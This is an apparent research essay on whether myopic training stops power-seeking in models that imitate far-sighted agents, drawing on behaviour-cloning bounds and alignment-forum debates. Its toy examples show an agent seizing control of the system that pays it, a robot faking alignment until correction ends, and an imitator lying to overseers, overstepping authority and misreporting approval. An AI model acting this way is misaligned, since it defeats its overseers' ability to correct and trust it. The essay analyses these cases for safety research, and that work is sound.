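# Whether myopic training removes power-seeking when models imitate power-seeking agents

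## Short-sighted training, imitation and power-seeking

Myopic training scores each of an AI system's actions without giving it credit for later rewards. AI safety researchers have proposed it as a safeguard against power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from shutdown because they help with many later aims. Training that never rewards a system for the later effects of its actions does not reward it for building up power. But language models first learn to imitate the writing of humans, who plan ahead and some of whom seek power, so the safeguard may work differently on these models.

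### Why long-term goals favour power

Saving money is an everyday example. A person can put aside part of each month's pay without knowing what the money is for. It will help if they later want a house or a year off work, or if they fall ill and want only to get better. But saving requires some interest in the future. Someone who cared about nothing beyond this evening would gain nothing from a savings account.

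Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They also use money to explain this definition, and contrast it with a person under physical restraint, who has little power because they can pursue hardly any goals. Shutting down an AI system limits its ability to pursue goals even more completely.

The general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Its best-known advocates are Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses intermediate goals including survival, resources, information, better thinking and keeping one's options open.

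*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the further claim that agents will actually pursue these things. Power may raise an agent's chance of reaching some goal, but agents have many goals and are often unwilling to sacrifice the rest for one of them. Most people would like more money but do not steal. This is a fair objection to confident predictions of power-seeking, but it does not address the point on which the case for myopia depends. The benefits of power come later, so an agent with no stake in later outcomes lacks the usual reason to want it.

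### Rewards and the planning horizon

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. In a modern AI system, the policy is a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a program or a human judge returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. Training usually runs in episodes, each with a beginning and an end, such as one game of chess or one attempt at a programming task.

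Many actions pay off only after a delay, so designers have to decide how much a delayed reward should count. They usually do it with a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. The value of a course of action is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. A reward of 100 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 90 if γ is 0.99 and for about 0.1 if γ is 0.5. If γ is 0 it counts for nothing. The discount factor thus sets the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the consequences of an action count.

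Turner and colleagues show how this affects the incentive to seek power in a small artificial world. An agent must go left or right, and the region to the right contains a copy of everything on the left, plus some further options. They prove that going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left. Having more options raises the reward an agent can expect. For example, if each place carries a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one place can expect 1/2, while an agent free to settle in the better of two places can expect 2/3.

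With γ at 0, the agent at the fork compares only the rewards at the next place on the left and on the right. If both rewards come from the same distribution, each side is equally likely to have the higher one, and the extra options beyond make no difference. The theorems concern optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible, and a trained policy may collect much less.

### Imitation and next-token prediction

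Imitation learning needs no reward. The training data record the actions of a demonstrator (a person, another AI system, or a character in a story), and training raises the probability that the model being trained, the imitator, assigns to the same actions in the same situations.

Language models begin with a task of this kind, next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model reads the opening of a text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. It then receives a penalty, or loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the total is

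−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after reading the first. Each term scores one token. The earlier tokens in each term come from the original text, whatever the model itself would have written, so a prediction cannot change what the model has to predict next. For this reason, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains, the model has no incentive to pick a token that would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

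A model's computation can still serve predictions beyond the one being scored. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, later positions in a text draw on computations made at earlier positions, and training adjusts the earlier computations to help with the later predictions too. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also describes an informal test that compared four transformers trained without this adjustment with four ordinary ones, at sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The altered models did almost as well as the ordinary ones at the smallest size but fell further behind as size increased. The post gives no figures, so the result is only suggestive.

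Training text comes from many demonstrators, so a language model can produce many personas, which are consistent characters with their own manner and apparent aims. Developers usually then train the model further with reinforcement learning, so both imitation and reinforcement learning shape the finished system.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

A model has myopic cognition if it does not choose actions for the sake of their later consequences. Myopic training is a property of the training procedure, and it does not guarantee that the resulting model has myopic cognition. Consider a model that learns to predict a chess master's next move. The loss covers only that move, but the master looked several moves ahead before making it, and the model may have to do the same to predict it well. A model that does this is thinking about the future, but its score does not show whether it also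 chooses its outputs to bring about a particular future.

Approval reward, which scores an action by how good an overseer expects it to be, raises a similar difficulty. An overseer who approves of an email because it should win over a client has already looked ahead, and a model that learns to earn this approval may learn to look ahead too. Researchers have since used the method against reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed one version, MONA, on the podcast AXRP (2025).

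Part of the trouble is that researchers have used one word for several things. In an online exchange in 2020, Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and critics of his proposals distinguished three meanings of "myopic" training:

- The discount factor is zero.
- The discount factor is zero, and training also favours agents that do not cooperate with their own past selves.
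- The evaluation of the model takes place without a human looking at its output.

A toy problem in *Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Hubinger, 2021) shows why the condition about past selves is needed. Pressing a button gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it every time. But suppose the agent thinks the previous episode's agent is so similar that both will make the same choice. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it ends up with 0. So it refrains, and its behavior looks like that of an agent that cares about the next episode.

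The condition about human evaluators divides the cases differently. Approval reward can have a discount factor of zero, but it fails this condition because a human evaluates the output. Some imitation methods meet it even though they train on whole sequences of actions with a discount factor above zero, because they compare the model's behaviour with recordings of an expert and need no human evaluation. Hubinger cared about this condition because he wanted the model's target to be independent of what the model produced. One critic replied that most ordinary reinforcement learning would then count as myopic, since a program assigns the reward, and saw no reason why an automatic judge should make a model less far-sighted than a human judge would. The critic seems right as far as cognition is concerned. The zero-discount meaning is standard in reinforcement learning. Next-token prediction fits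 it closely, since each prediction is scored immediately, and also meets the condition about human evaluators.

### The hope that myopia rules out deception

Hubinger became interested in myopia because he was worried about deception. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which he wrote with four colleagues, introduced the idea of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. The paper illustrates this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The designers want the robot to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B. It will run five episodes, and the designers can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, they will change its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can reach B in the remaining three. A robot that knows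 this and wants to reach B as often as possible across all five episodes will therefore go to A during training.

Pretending means giving up B now to reach it later, so whether the robot pretends depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the robot discounts rewards by a factor of γ for each episode of delay. Going to B at once is worth 1, and pretending is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, which exceeds 1 only if γ is above roughly 0.68. At γ = 0 pretending is worth nothing, so the robot heads straight for B while its designers can still correct it.

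*Risks from Learned Optimization* likewise lists a goal that extends across parameter updates, the adjustments that training makes to the network, as a condition for deceptive alignment. The model must also understand what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end. Designers can do little to keep a capable model from understanding its situation, since ordinary text and data may reveal it. But a model whose goals don't extend beyond the current episode has no motive to protect them from the next update.

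*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, another essay that Hubinger co-wrote in 2021, traces this use of myopia to his 2019 post on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction. In that post he imagined a system that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it. He thought this kind of myopia was not enough for safety on its own, but he expected it to prevent deceptive alignment. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, also from 2019, lists myopia, corrigibility and non-deception as properties that a training process might enforce.

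Myopia was attractive in practice because it might be easier to verify than the absence of deception. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) pointed out that a deceptive model may try to hide its deception, which makes a direct search for it unreliable. Confirming that a model is myopic would rule out deception indirectly. The paper defined a myopic model as one that determines its output by a fixed standard, and a non-myopic model as one that determines its output by the output's consequences.

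Hubinger's example of a fixed standard was closeness to HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who have copies to help them in turn. A model that just matches HCH's answer to each question would inherit the care and judgment of the people in the process. Hubinger noted that a far-sighted imitator could instead give needlessly simple answers, because a person who relies on simple answers is easier to predict next time.

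Xu and Hubinger conceded that myopia still lacked a precise definition. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* adds that a fixed time limit is hard to choose, because a short one may leave the system incompetent and a long one leaves room for deception.

These arguments all assume a good demonstrator. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats a myopic imitator as safe on the premise that a human would take only safe actions, and Hubinger chose HCH as an ideal to imitate because he hoped it could be made trustworthy. But ordinary training text includes the words of real and fictional fraudsters and usurpers, and may include the outputs of AI systems with their own aims. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* raises the possibility that a model may learn to predict agents that seek power or deceive their overseers. The training doesn't reward such a model for later gains, but the agents it copies acted for later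 gains at every step. The question is what happens to their foresight, and to the harm they intended, when a model learns their behaviour one step at a time.

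## How one-step imitation copies a long-term plan

An imitator minimizes its loss by giving each action the same probability the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator chose actions for their later effects, the best imitator chooses those actions just as often, even though each term in its loss concerns a single step.

### An exact copy has the lowest loss

Take one situation that comes up many times in the training data. Let d(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a there, and m(a) the probability that the imitator gives to it. As in next-token prediction, each recorded action adds −log m(a) to the loss. Action a makes up a share d(a) of the recordings, so the average loss is

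L(m) = −Σ d(a) log m(a)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. This average is the cross-entropy. An exact copy has m(a) = d(a) for every action, and its loss is −Σ d(a) log d(a). Any other imitator has an excess loss of

L(m) − L(d) = Σ d(a) log (d(a) / m(a))

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. Putting m(a)/d(a) in place of x gives

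Σ d(a) log (m(a) / d(a)) ≤ Σ m(a) − Σ d(a)

The left-hand side is the negative of the excess loss. The demonstrator's probabilities add up to 1 and the imitator's cannot add up to more, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The excess loss is therefore zero for an exact copy and positive for everything else.

Suppose the demonstrator takes one of two actions 80% of the time and the other 20%. An imitator that assigns the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.50. One that splits its probability evenly has an average loss of 0.69. One that puts 99% on the more common action has an average loss of 0.93, because its loss is 4.6 whenever the demonstrator takes the rarer action.

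The discount factor does not appear in this derivation. A demonstrator's foresight affects which actions it takes, so d(a) already includes the effects of that foresight. An imitator that matches d(a) reproduces those effects without receiving a score for them. The derivation does not show whether the imitator itself plans.

Matching single actions is enough to match whole runs. The probability of a run is a product, in which s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations and a₁, a₂ and so on the actions:

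P(s₁) × d(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × d(a₂ | s₂) × …

The factors marked P describe how the world responds, and they are the same whoever is acting. If m equals d in every situation, each possible run is as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of one-step losses, plus terms that training cannot change. Minimizing the sum of one-step losses therefore means finding the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable.

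Foster, Block and Misra (2024) use this identity in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* as the basis for their analysis of behaviour cloning, the technical name for this kind of imitation learning. Their demonstrator can be any policy, good or bad. For a language model, the product is the probability of an entire text. A model that perfectly predicted every next word of a con artist's letters would write letters that gained the reader's trust on page one and asked for money on page five as often as the con artist did.

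### A takeover in three steps

Suppose an AI agent runs for three steps and makes one choice, at the start. If it works, it earns 1 at every step. If it spends the first step taking control of the system that pays it, it earns nothing at that step and 3 at each of the next two. With a discount factor of 0.9, working is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and taking control is worth 0 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 5.13. With a discount factor of 0, only the first step counts, and working wins by 1 to 0. The two plans tie when

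1 + γ + γ² = 3γ + 3γ²

which happens at γ ≈ 0.37.

| Discount factor | Value of working | Value of taking control | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Work |
| 0.37 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.13 | Take control |

Suppose two new models are both trained myopically. One learns from the rewards with γ set to 0. It gets 1 for working and 0 for taking control, so it learns to work. The other learns to imitate recordings of an agent that planned with γ = 0.9. Every recording begins with the agent taking control, so the imitator's loss at the first step is −log m(take control). This loss falls to zero only when the imitator gives taking control a probability of 1, so it learns to take control. Neither model's training gave an action credit for a later reward.

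Myopic reward training prevents the takeover because the takeover's first step earns no reward. In imitation, the score doesn't depend on the reward at each step. An action scores well if the demonstrator took it, and this demonstrator took the first step to get the later rewards of 3.

The demonstrators need not all behave alike. If 20% of them take control and 80% work, and nothing in the recorded situation tells them apart, the lowest-loss imitator takes control 20% of the time. It does not settle on some mild compromise between working and taking over. Once it has taken control, its situation matches only the recordings of demonstrators who did the same, and it carries on as they did. (With richer data, the context can shift these odds by indicating which kind of demonstrator is acting.)

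The 20% figure assumes that the operators sample the model's actions at random from its probabilities. If they always use the most probable action, this imitator never takes control, but an imitator of a group in which 60% take control would do so every time. With random sampling, even if only one demonstrator in a thousand takes control, a faithful imitator has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand runs.

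### Is the copying myopic in any useful sense?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised this question in the 2020 exchange about the meaning of myopia. His example was Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and does as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate towards

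r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The trained agent takes whichever action has the highest Q.

In the three-step example with γ = 0.9, the Q-value of each first action includes the discounted rewards from later steps. An agent that has taken control can expect 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 from the second step onwards, so Q for taking control settles at 0 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 5.13. An agent that has worked once can expect 1.9, so Q for working settles at 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71.

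A second model that imitates the finished Q-learner one action at a time will behave just as the Q-learner does. Demski saw no significant difference between the two and thought it misleading to call the imitation myopic. He thought a useful notion of myopic training should ensure that small errors in the score are unlikely to cause huge errors in outcomes. One-step imitation does not automatically ensure this. If the demonstrator is HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, independent errors in separate answers would do little harm, but one wrong conclusion about human values could spread along the tree and corrupt many answers.

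Hubinger accepted that training a model on Q-values one step at a time is no different from Q-learning, but he denied that this makes the resulting models work the same way internally. If a Q-learning agent has some odd habit, its imitator will pick up the habit, while a model that optimises the reward directly will not. Suppose the agent that takes control of the payment system also keeps honest accounts of what it takes, which earns it no reward. An imitator will keep honest accounts too. This helps when the demonstrator has scruples that a reward would leave out, as Hubinger hoped HCH would, but it doesn't prevent the takeover, which the imitator also copies.

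### Deception carries over too

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger proposed building agents that care only about their next action. He suggested that such an agent could still do far-sighted work by imitating a far-sighted process such as HCH. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments that calling the parts of a system short-sighted changes nothing, because a system designing a tiny machine that must work properly for hours or days has to reason about hours and days somewhere. Hubinger agreed, and said the model he had in mind would reason about distant consequences as much as it needed to, but only to produce the action that HCH would have produced.

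The commenter dxu, extrapolating Yudkowsky's view without necessarily endorsing it, argued that a copy may be too coarse to reproduce the foresight that makes the original process useful. A copy good enough to reproduce that foresight would be no safer than the original, because it would reproduce the dangers too. Hubinger replied that the copy would at least not be deceptive, and asked what would make a myopic agent deceive anyone. dxu then asked why a faithful copy would not also be deceptive if the original process had reason to deceive people in some circumstances.

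Hubinger called this "obviously true". His solution was not to imitate a process that would deceive.

If we replace "take control" in the three-step example with "tell the overseer a lie that will help later", the numbers stay the same, so the imitator lies. dxu had also argued that deception and useful planning come from the same kind of reasoning, so any filter that could separate them would have to contain a good deal of human values. Hubinger wanted a demonstrator that was not deceptive to begin with, which would make a filter unnecessary.

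Hubinger wanted to copy such a demonstrator rather than run it directly because processes like HCH are far too inefficient to run, and a trained model might produce their answers with far less compute. dxu then asked what myopia added to the plan, and doubted that any process could be both powerful and free of deception.

A model could be trained to act like Bob, a trustworthy and clever man, and then run a million times faster. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, suggested that myopia's role in the proposal is to keep the copying from introducing deception that Bob never had. The copy would still make plans and pursue results, as Bob does. On this reading, Hubinger's hopes for myopia are compatible with the central result, but they depend on finding the right person to imitate.

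### Where the copy departs from the demonstrator

Real imitators copy the demonstrator imperfectly because they learn from a limited number of recordings, which may not include things it does rarely. If the demonstrator seizes control in one run out of a thousand, there is about a 61% chance that none of 500 recordings will show it. An imitator trained on recordings like these may look safer than the agent it copies, but it has had no example of how the demonstrator behaves when it seizes control.

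Limited data can also leave unclear how far ahead a demonstrator plans. In the three-step example, every agent with a discount factor above 0.37 takes control, so recordings of an agent with γ = 0.4 look identical to recordings of one with γ = 0.99. The two agents would act differently if the reward for taking control came only after twenty steps. An imitator trained only on the three-step choice has to extrapolate to that case, and may end up more or less patient than its demonstrator.

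In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) discuss an argument, which they attribute to the AI researcher David Krueger, that the extrapolation will go in the dangerous direction. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal the way a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might learn the first, and the best possible way might include taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to explain all of its training data, and even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper behave nothing like an agent that would seize the planet to guarantee the result. A model that expected ordinary human effort in most situations and perfect planning in a few would be more complicated without fitting the data any better.

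The reply is convincing for human data, which contain many examples of people settling for a good enough result. It would be weaker for recordings of an AI agent that had already learned to play almost optimally through reinforcement learning.

Hidden information causes a different kind of error. Suppose a finance officer moves a company's reserves only after the board telephones to approve it, which happens on 5% of days. The recordings show the officer's screen but not the telephone calls. An imitator that sees only the screen gets its lowest possible one-step loss by moving the reserves on a random 5% of days. On 95% of those days, the board hasn't approved the move, so the imitator exceeds the authority that the officer always stayed within. The imitator's runs differ from the officer's because its actions don't depend on the calls.

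In the recordings, the board approved every transfer beforehand, and the officer mentioned the approval in the daily report. If the copy moves the reserves without approval and then writes the report, it will probably state falsely that the board approved, without any aim of deceiving the reader.

Missing information can also spoil a harmful plan. If a guard is away one night in five, a thief who strikes only on those nights never gets caught. A copy of the thief that cannot tell when the guard is away will strike on one night in five at random, and will meet the guard on 80% of its attempts.

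### How errors build up over a run

Over many steps, small errors can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the average probability that the copy chooses a wrong action in the situations the demonstrator meets. If each step carries a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost, then

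J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

If one error didn't lead to others, errors would add only Tε. The extra factor of T arises because a wrong action can take the copy into situations that no recording covers, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. Language models face this risk because they train on text that other people wrote, but in use they continue text that they have partly written themselves.

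*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives a bound on how many steps a copy wastes after its first error. If the copy errs with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it wastes the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a T-step task. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and summing over t shows that the expected number of wasted steps is at most T²ε, and never more than T. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the copy wastes about 5 steps of a 100-step task on average, but about 370 steps of a 1,000-step task.

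Ross and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of T. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner also trains on these answers. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

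*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) restates the bound for a demonstrator and a copy that act indefinitely, with later rewards discounted:

V(demonstrator) − V(copy) ≤ 2√2 × R × √ε / (1 − γ)²

V is the total discounted reward, R is the largest possible reward for one step, and ε is a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the excess loss from the derivation above. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead results count when someone compares the copy with the original, and it plays no part in training the copy. The denominator is 1 at γ = 0 and one hundredth at γ = 0.9, so the same excess loss can lower V by up to a hundred times as much at the longer horizon. Poor copying therefore threatens long plans most, and a takeover would usually require one.

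That might seem reassuring, but the bound describes the worst case, and Foster and colleagues prove that imitators can often do much better. When the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the shortfall is at most

8R × log(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of recorded runs and N is the number of policies the learner can choose among. The number of steps does not appear.

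The proof uses the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is acting, because both face the same situations until the first departure. The copy can fall short of the demonstrator by at most R in a run, and it doesn't fall short at all in a run without a departure. Its average shortfall is therefore at most R times the chance of departing, and the logarithmic loss keeps that chance small for the run as a whole.

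The result holds only if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Otherwise, the shortfall can again grow with the number of steps. The learner should also use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because a separate policy for each step would make N grow with the length of the task. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take four times as many recordings.

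Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training neural networks with reinforcement learning and then training new networks of the same design to copy them. One task was to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, and another was to play the Atari game Beamrider. Relative to the originals, the copies did about as well in long runs as in short ones when walking, and slightly better in long runs when playing Beamrider. In a third task, closing sequences of brackets in the right order, the copies did worse as the sequences got longer. The researchers attributed this to the original networks, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

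None of these tasks involved seizing power. But the walking figure earned reward for moving forward and staying upright, so its movements had to prepare for later steps, and the copies learned those movements from a loss that did not include the reward. Compounding errors are a poor safeguard against copied plans when the model is large and the recordings are plentiful.

### Imperfect copies at scale

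The bound from Ross and colleagues holds for any cost between 0 and 1, so the cost can be set to 1 for a step that harms someone and 0 for any other step. If the demonstrator never harms anyone, the expected number of harmful steps by the copy is at most T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a million, that is an average of at most one harmful step per hundred runs. For a million steps at the same error rate, the bound is a million harmful steps, so it does not rule out harm at every step.

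Yudkowsky raised an objection of this kind to the story about Bob. He expected other AI systems to end the world long before anyone had a copy of Bob faithful enough to do unlimited amounts of work. He thought the copies people could actually make would be imperfect and would kill everyone if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Harris asked whether this held even if the errors were random rather than hostile. Yudkowsky said that was closer to his view, and added that sufficiently complicated uses of Bob would break even a perfect copy, because they would break the real Bob.

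Hubinger agreed that scaling up a simple imitation of Bob would be unsafe, because a model that behaves like Bob in training may have learned a different objective that happens to produce Bob-like behaviour there. By contrast, John Wentworth, another commenter, argued that an AI that imitates people is roughly as safe as those people, as long as it imitates them correctly and does the kind of work they would have done. Running a million fast copies of Bob puts both conditions in doubt.

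Cohen and Hutter think an advanced imitator would meet the first condition well enough. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took over and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely bad imitation of any human, and training strongly penalizes bad imitation.

The bounds cover only how often the copy departs from the demonstrator, not what it does afterward, so they cannot settle this disagreement. After a departure, the copy will often just fail at the task, and taking over the world by accident would require a long series of errors that all happened to help. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the errors adding up to a competent plan, and his comments in the exchange do not explain why they would. But Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns only total control followed by extinction. People have embezzled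 from their employers, rigged elections and overthrown governments, and a model can learn to do the same by copying them accurately.

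## Whether an imitator of planners gains goals of its own

A model that imitates an embezzler's letters will ask for money where the embezzler would have. It may do so because it has learned what such letters look like, because it works out what an embezzler would write next, or because it has acquired its own goal of getting money. The training score can be the same in all three cases, and the difference shows only in situations the training data never covered.

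### Copying, simulating and wanting

Suppose the recordings show an ambitious manager who gains control of one company after another by befriending board members before every vote. They also show many other people at work, such as secretaries who take honest minutes. Three quite different models could predict all this well.

A copier has learned what the manager does in particular situations, such as writing friendly notes to the board before a vote. A simulator plans as the manager would and outputs the result as its prediction. A goal-seeker wants influence for itself and imitates the people in the recordings as long as that serves its aim.

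| Situation | Copier | Simulator | Goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager faces a board vote, as in the recordings | Courts the board | Courts the board | Courts the board |
| The manager joins a company that one family owns and that has no board | Unreliable | Courts the family | Courts the family |
| A secretary takes minutes at a new company | Writes ordinary minutes | Writes ordinary minutes | Slants the minutes if that would gain it influence |

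The family company test identifies the copier but cannot distinguish the simulator from the goal-seeker. The minutes test can distinguish them, because the goal-seeker keeps its aim when the manager is not involved. This test may still fail, because a goal-seeker that expects someone to check the minutes will keep them accurate.

The simulator can do harm, because anyone who asks it to act as the manager gets a competent plan for taking over a company the manager never saw. But unlike the goal-seeker's, its power-seeking depends on whom it is imitating.

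### Yudkowsky's claim and the five kinds of myopia

In a comment on Hubinger's 2021 post, TekhneMakre read Yudkowsky's objection as a kind of conservation law: if carrying out an AI's plans would bring about specific, far-off results, the AI must have reasoned about far-off consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading.

Alex Turner, lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, later argued that anything that reliably carries out an ambitious plan must respond differently to many different problems. If one of two roads to a shop may be closed, a traveller who always reaches the shop must act differently depending on which one is closed, and an ambitious plan can go wrong in many more ways than a shopping trip.

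This shows that someone has to do the reasoning, but not necessarily the imitator. If the recordings include both road closures, a copier can reach the shop every time by relying on the demonstrator's reasoning, but it gets stuck at an obstacle that no demonstrator met. The law therefore implies that a model which handles new obstacles well does more than copy. That model could be a simulator or a goal-seeker, since both satisfy the law equally well.

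TekhneMakre expected the far-sightedness to spread further, and distinguished five ways in which a system can be myopic:

- **Training.** The model gets no direct reward for giving up reward now in return for reward in later episodes.
- **Objective.** Working out the model's target takes no understanding of far-off consequences.
- **Behaviour.** The model's actions do not successfully aim at far-off results.
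- **Thought.** The model does not use an understanding of far-off consequences in its reasoning.
- **Values.** The model does not pursue particular far-off results.

A model that learns to imitate HCH, or Hubinger himself, is myopic in training. Its objective is not myopic, because working out what a planner would do seems to require understanding the plan, and if it imitates well, its behaviour is not myopic either. TekhneMakre argued that a model whose objective or behaviour is not myopic will by default not think myopically either, and that a model that thinks far ahead will by default come to value far-off results. A model with such values would almost certainly be deceptive.

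TekhneMakre had first posted a shorter version of this chain, from understanding far-off consequences to pursuing them. Hubinger replied that he agreed "by default but not by necessity". He was describing a kind of agent that could exist, and had left how to train one for later steps of his proposal. In response to the longer version, he challenged TekhneMakre to explain how a model whose goal is to imitate Evan Hubinger, who never deceives, would end up deceiving anyone.

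TekhneMakre replied that such a model would have to meet three conditions. It must be trying only to imitate, it must not adopt other aims in unfamiliar situations, and nothing in its training may push it into scheming. Hubinger thought that LCDT, his myopic decision theory, satisfied the first two, and that the third was the hard part. TekhneMakre doubted that it satisfied even the first, arguing that imitating a person takes a great deal of strategic thinking, and that a system that thinks strategically is already trying to do something besides imitate.

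In the manager example, the model would first go from copying behaviour to simulating the thinking behind it, and then to having values and pursuing goals of its own. The first step is well supported wherever the model copes with new situations. TekhneMakre's main argument for the second is that a program that reasons about how to reach distant results needs only a small change to pursue them. That is a good reason to check a model, but it doesn't show how often training makes the change.

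Hubinger conceded more than his reply to TekhneMakre suggests. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to plan for them anyway. Hubinger agreed that plain imitation training would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal, as he did in the case of copying Bob. His proposal therefore called for tools that could confirm a model was myopic while it was still unable to deceive, and for a training method that would keep it myopic. He guessed that the tools would be the hardest part.

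### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter are much more optimistic about plain imitation. Their basic argument is that a takeover ending in extinction would be a terrible imitation of any human. They conclude that anyone who predicts such a takeover has to defend every step in their account of how it would happen, and they rebut six such accounts.

The basic argument assumes human demonstrators. Recordings of AI agents that learned to take over simulated worlds would contain many successful takeovers, and a good imitator would reproduce them. Cohen and Hutter do not claim otherwise, but many people now train models partly on the output of other models, and the argument does not automatically apply to that data.

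**The rational subroutine.** Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that a system able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must be able to do such reasoning itself. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, the part of the system that does this reasoning then concludes that controlling humans is the best way to reach its ends. They reply that people reason about means and ends rather lazily, so a system that imitates people only needs to reason as lazily as they do.

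They also point out that a planning routine is a function. It must be given a goal, a list of available actions, and a description of what those actions do, and it returns a plan. Suppose an imitator runs the routine to predict how a person would get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. The output is a list of keystrokes in the machine's memory, and no computers get made unless something sends the emails. The routine would be dangerous by itself only if its available actions were writing values into that memory, and predicting a human doesn't require that.

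This is a good account of how a simulator can plan without pursuing anything, and it shows that TekhneMakre's step from thought to values is not automatic. It is less reassuring once a company connects the imitator to an email account, because the software then sends whatever the model predicts the person it imitates would send. If that person is ambitious, their plan may succeed even though the planning routine has not taken over.

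Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an imitator would have a goal that no demonstrator had. Predicting well requires choosing what to think about, and the part of the imitator that makes those choices, the attention director, has the goal of predicting accurately. Control over humanity would give it more resources for that. Cohen and Hutter reply that accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, and that the attention director's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation before the prediction came out. The simplest theory it could form is therefore that its influence ends at the prediction, even if it knows a lot about the world that the data describe.

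The reply is strongest for a model trained on a fixed collection of text. If developers later train the model on tasks where its outputs affect its later inputs, that training will provide evidence that its influence reaches further.

**The simplicity of optimality.** Krueger argues that pursuing a goal optimally is a simpler idea than pursuing it as a human would. Cohen and Hutter also consider a variant of this argument, in which the two ideas may be so close together inside a network that a messy learner learns the wrong one. They answer that training assesses each explanation by its own fit to the data, so an advanced learner will probably make any small edit that improves the fit.

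This reply depends on having data that can distinguish the two ideas. A collection edited to include only the manager's successes would omit much of that evidence.

**Deceptive alignment.** Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in *Risks from Learned Optimization* concern reinforcement learning, so they construct a version for imitation. In it, a goal-directed part of the network, the subagent, lets the network imitate humans faithfully until training ends.

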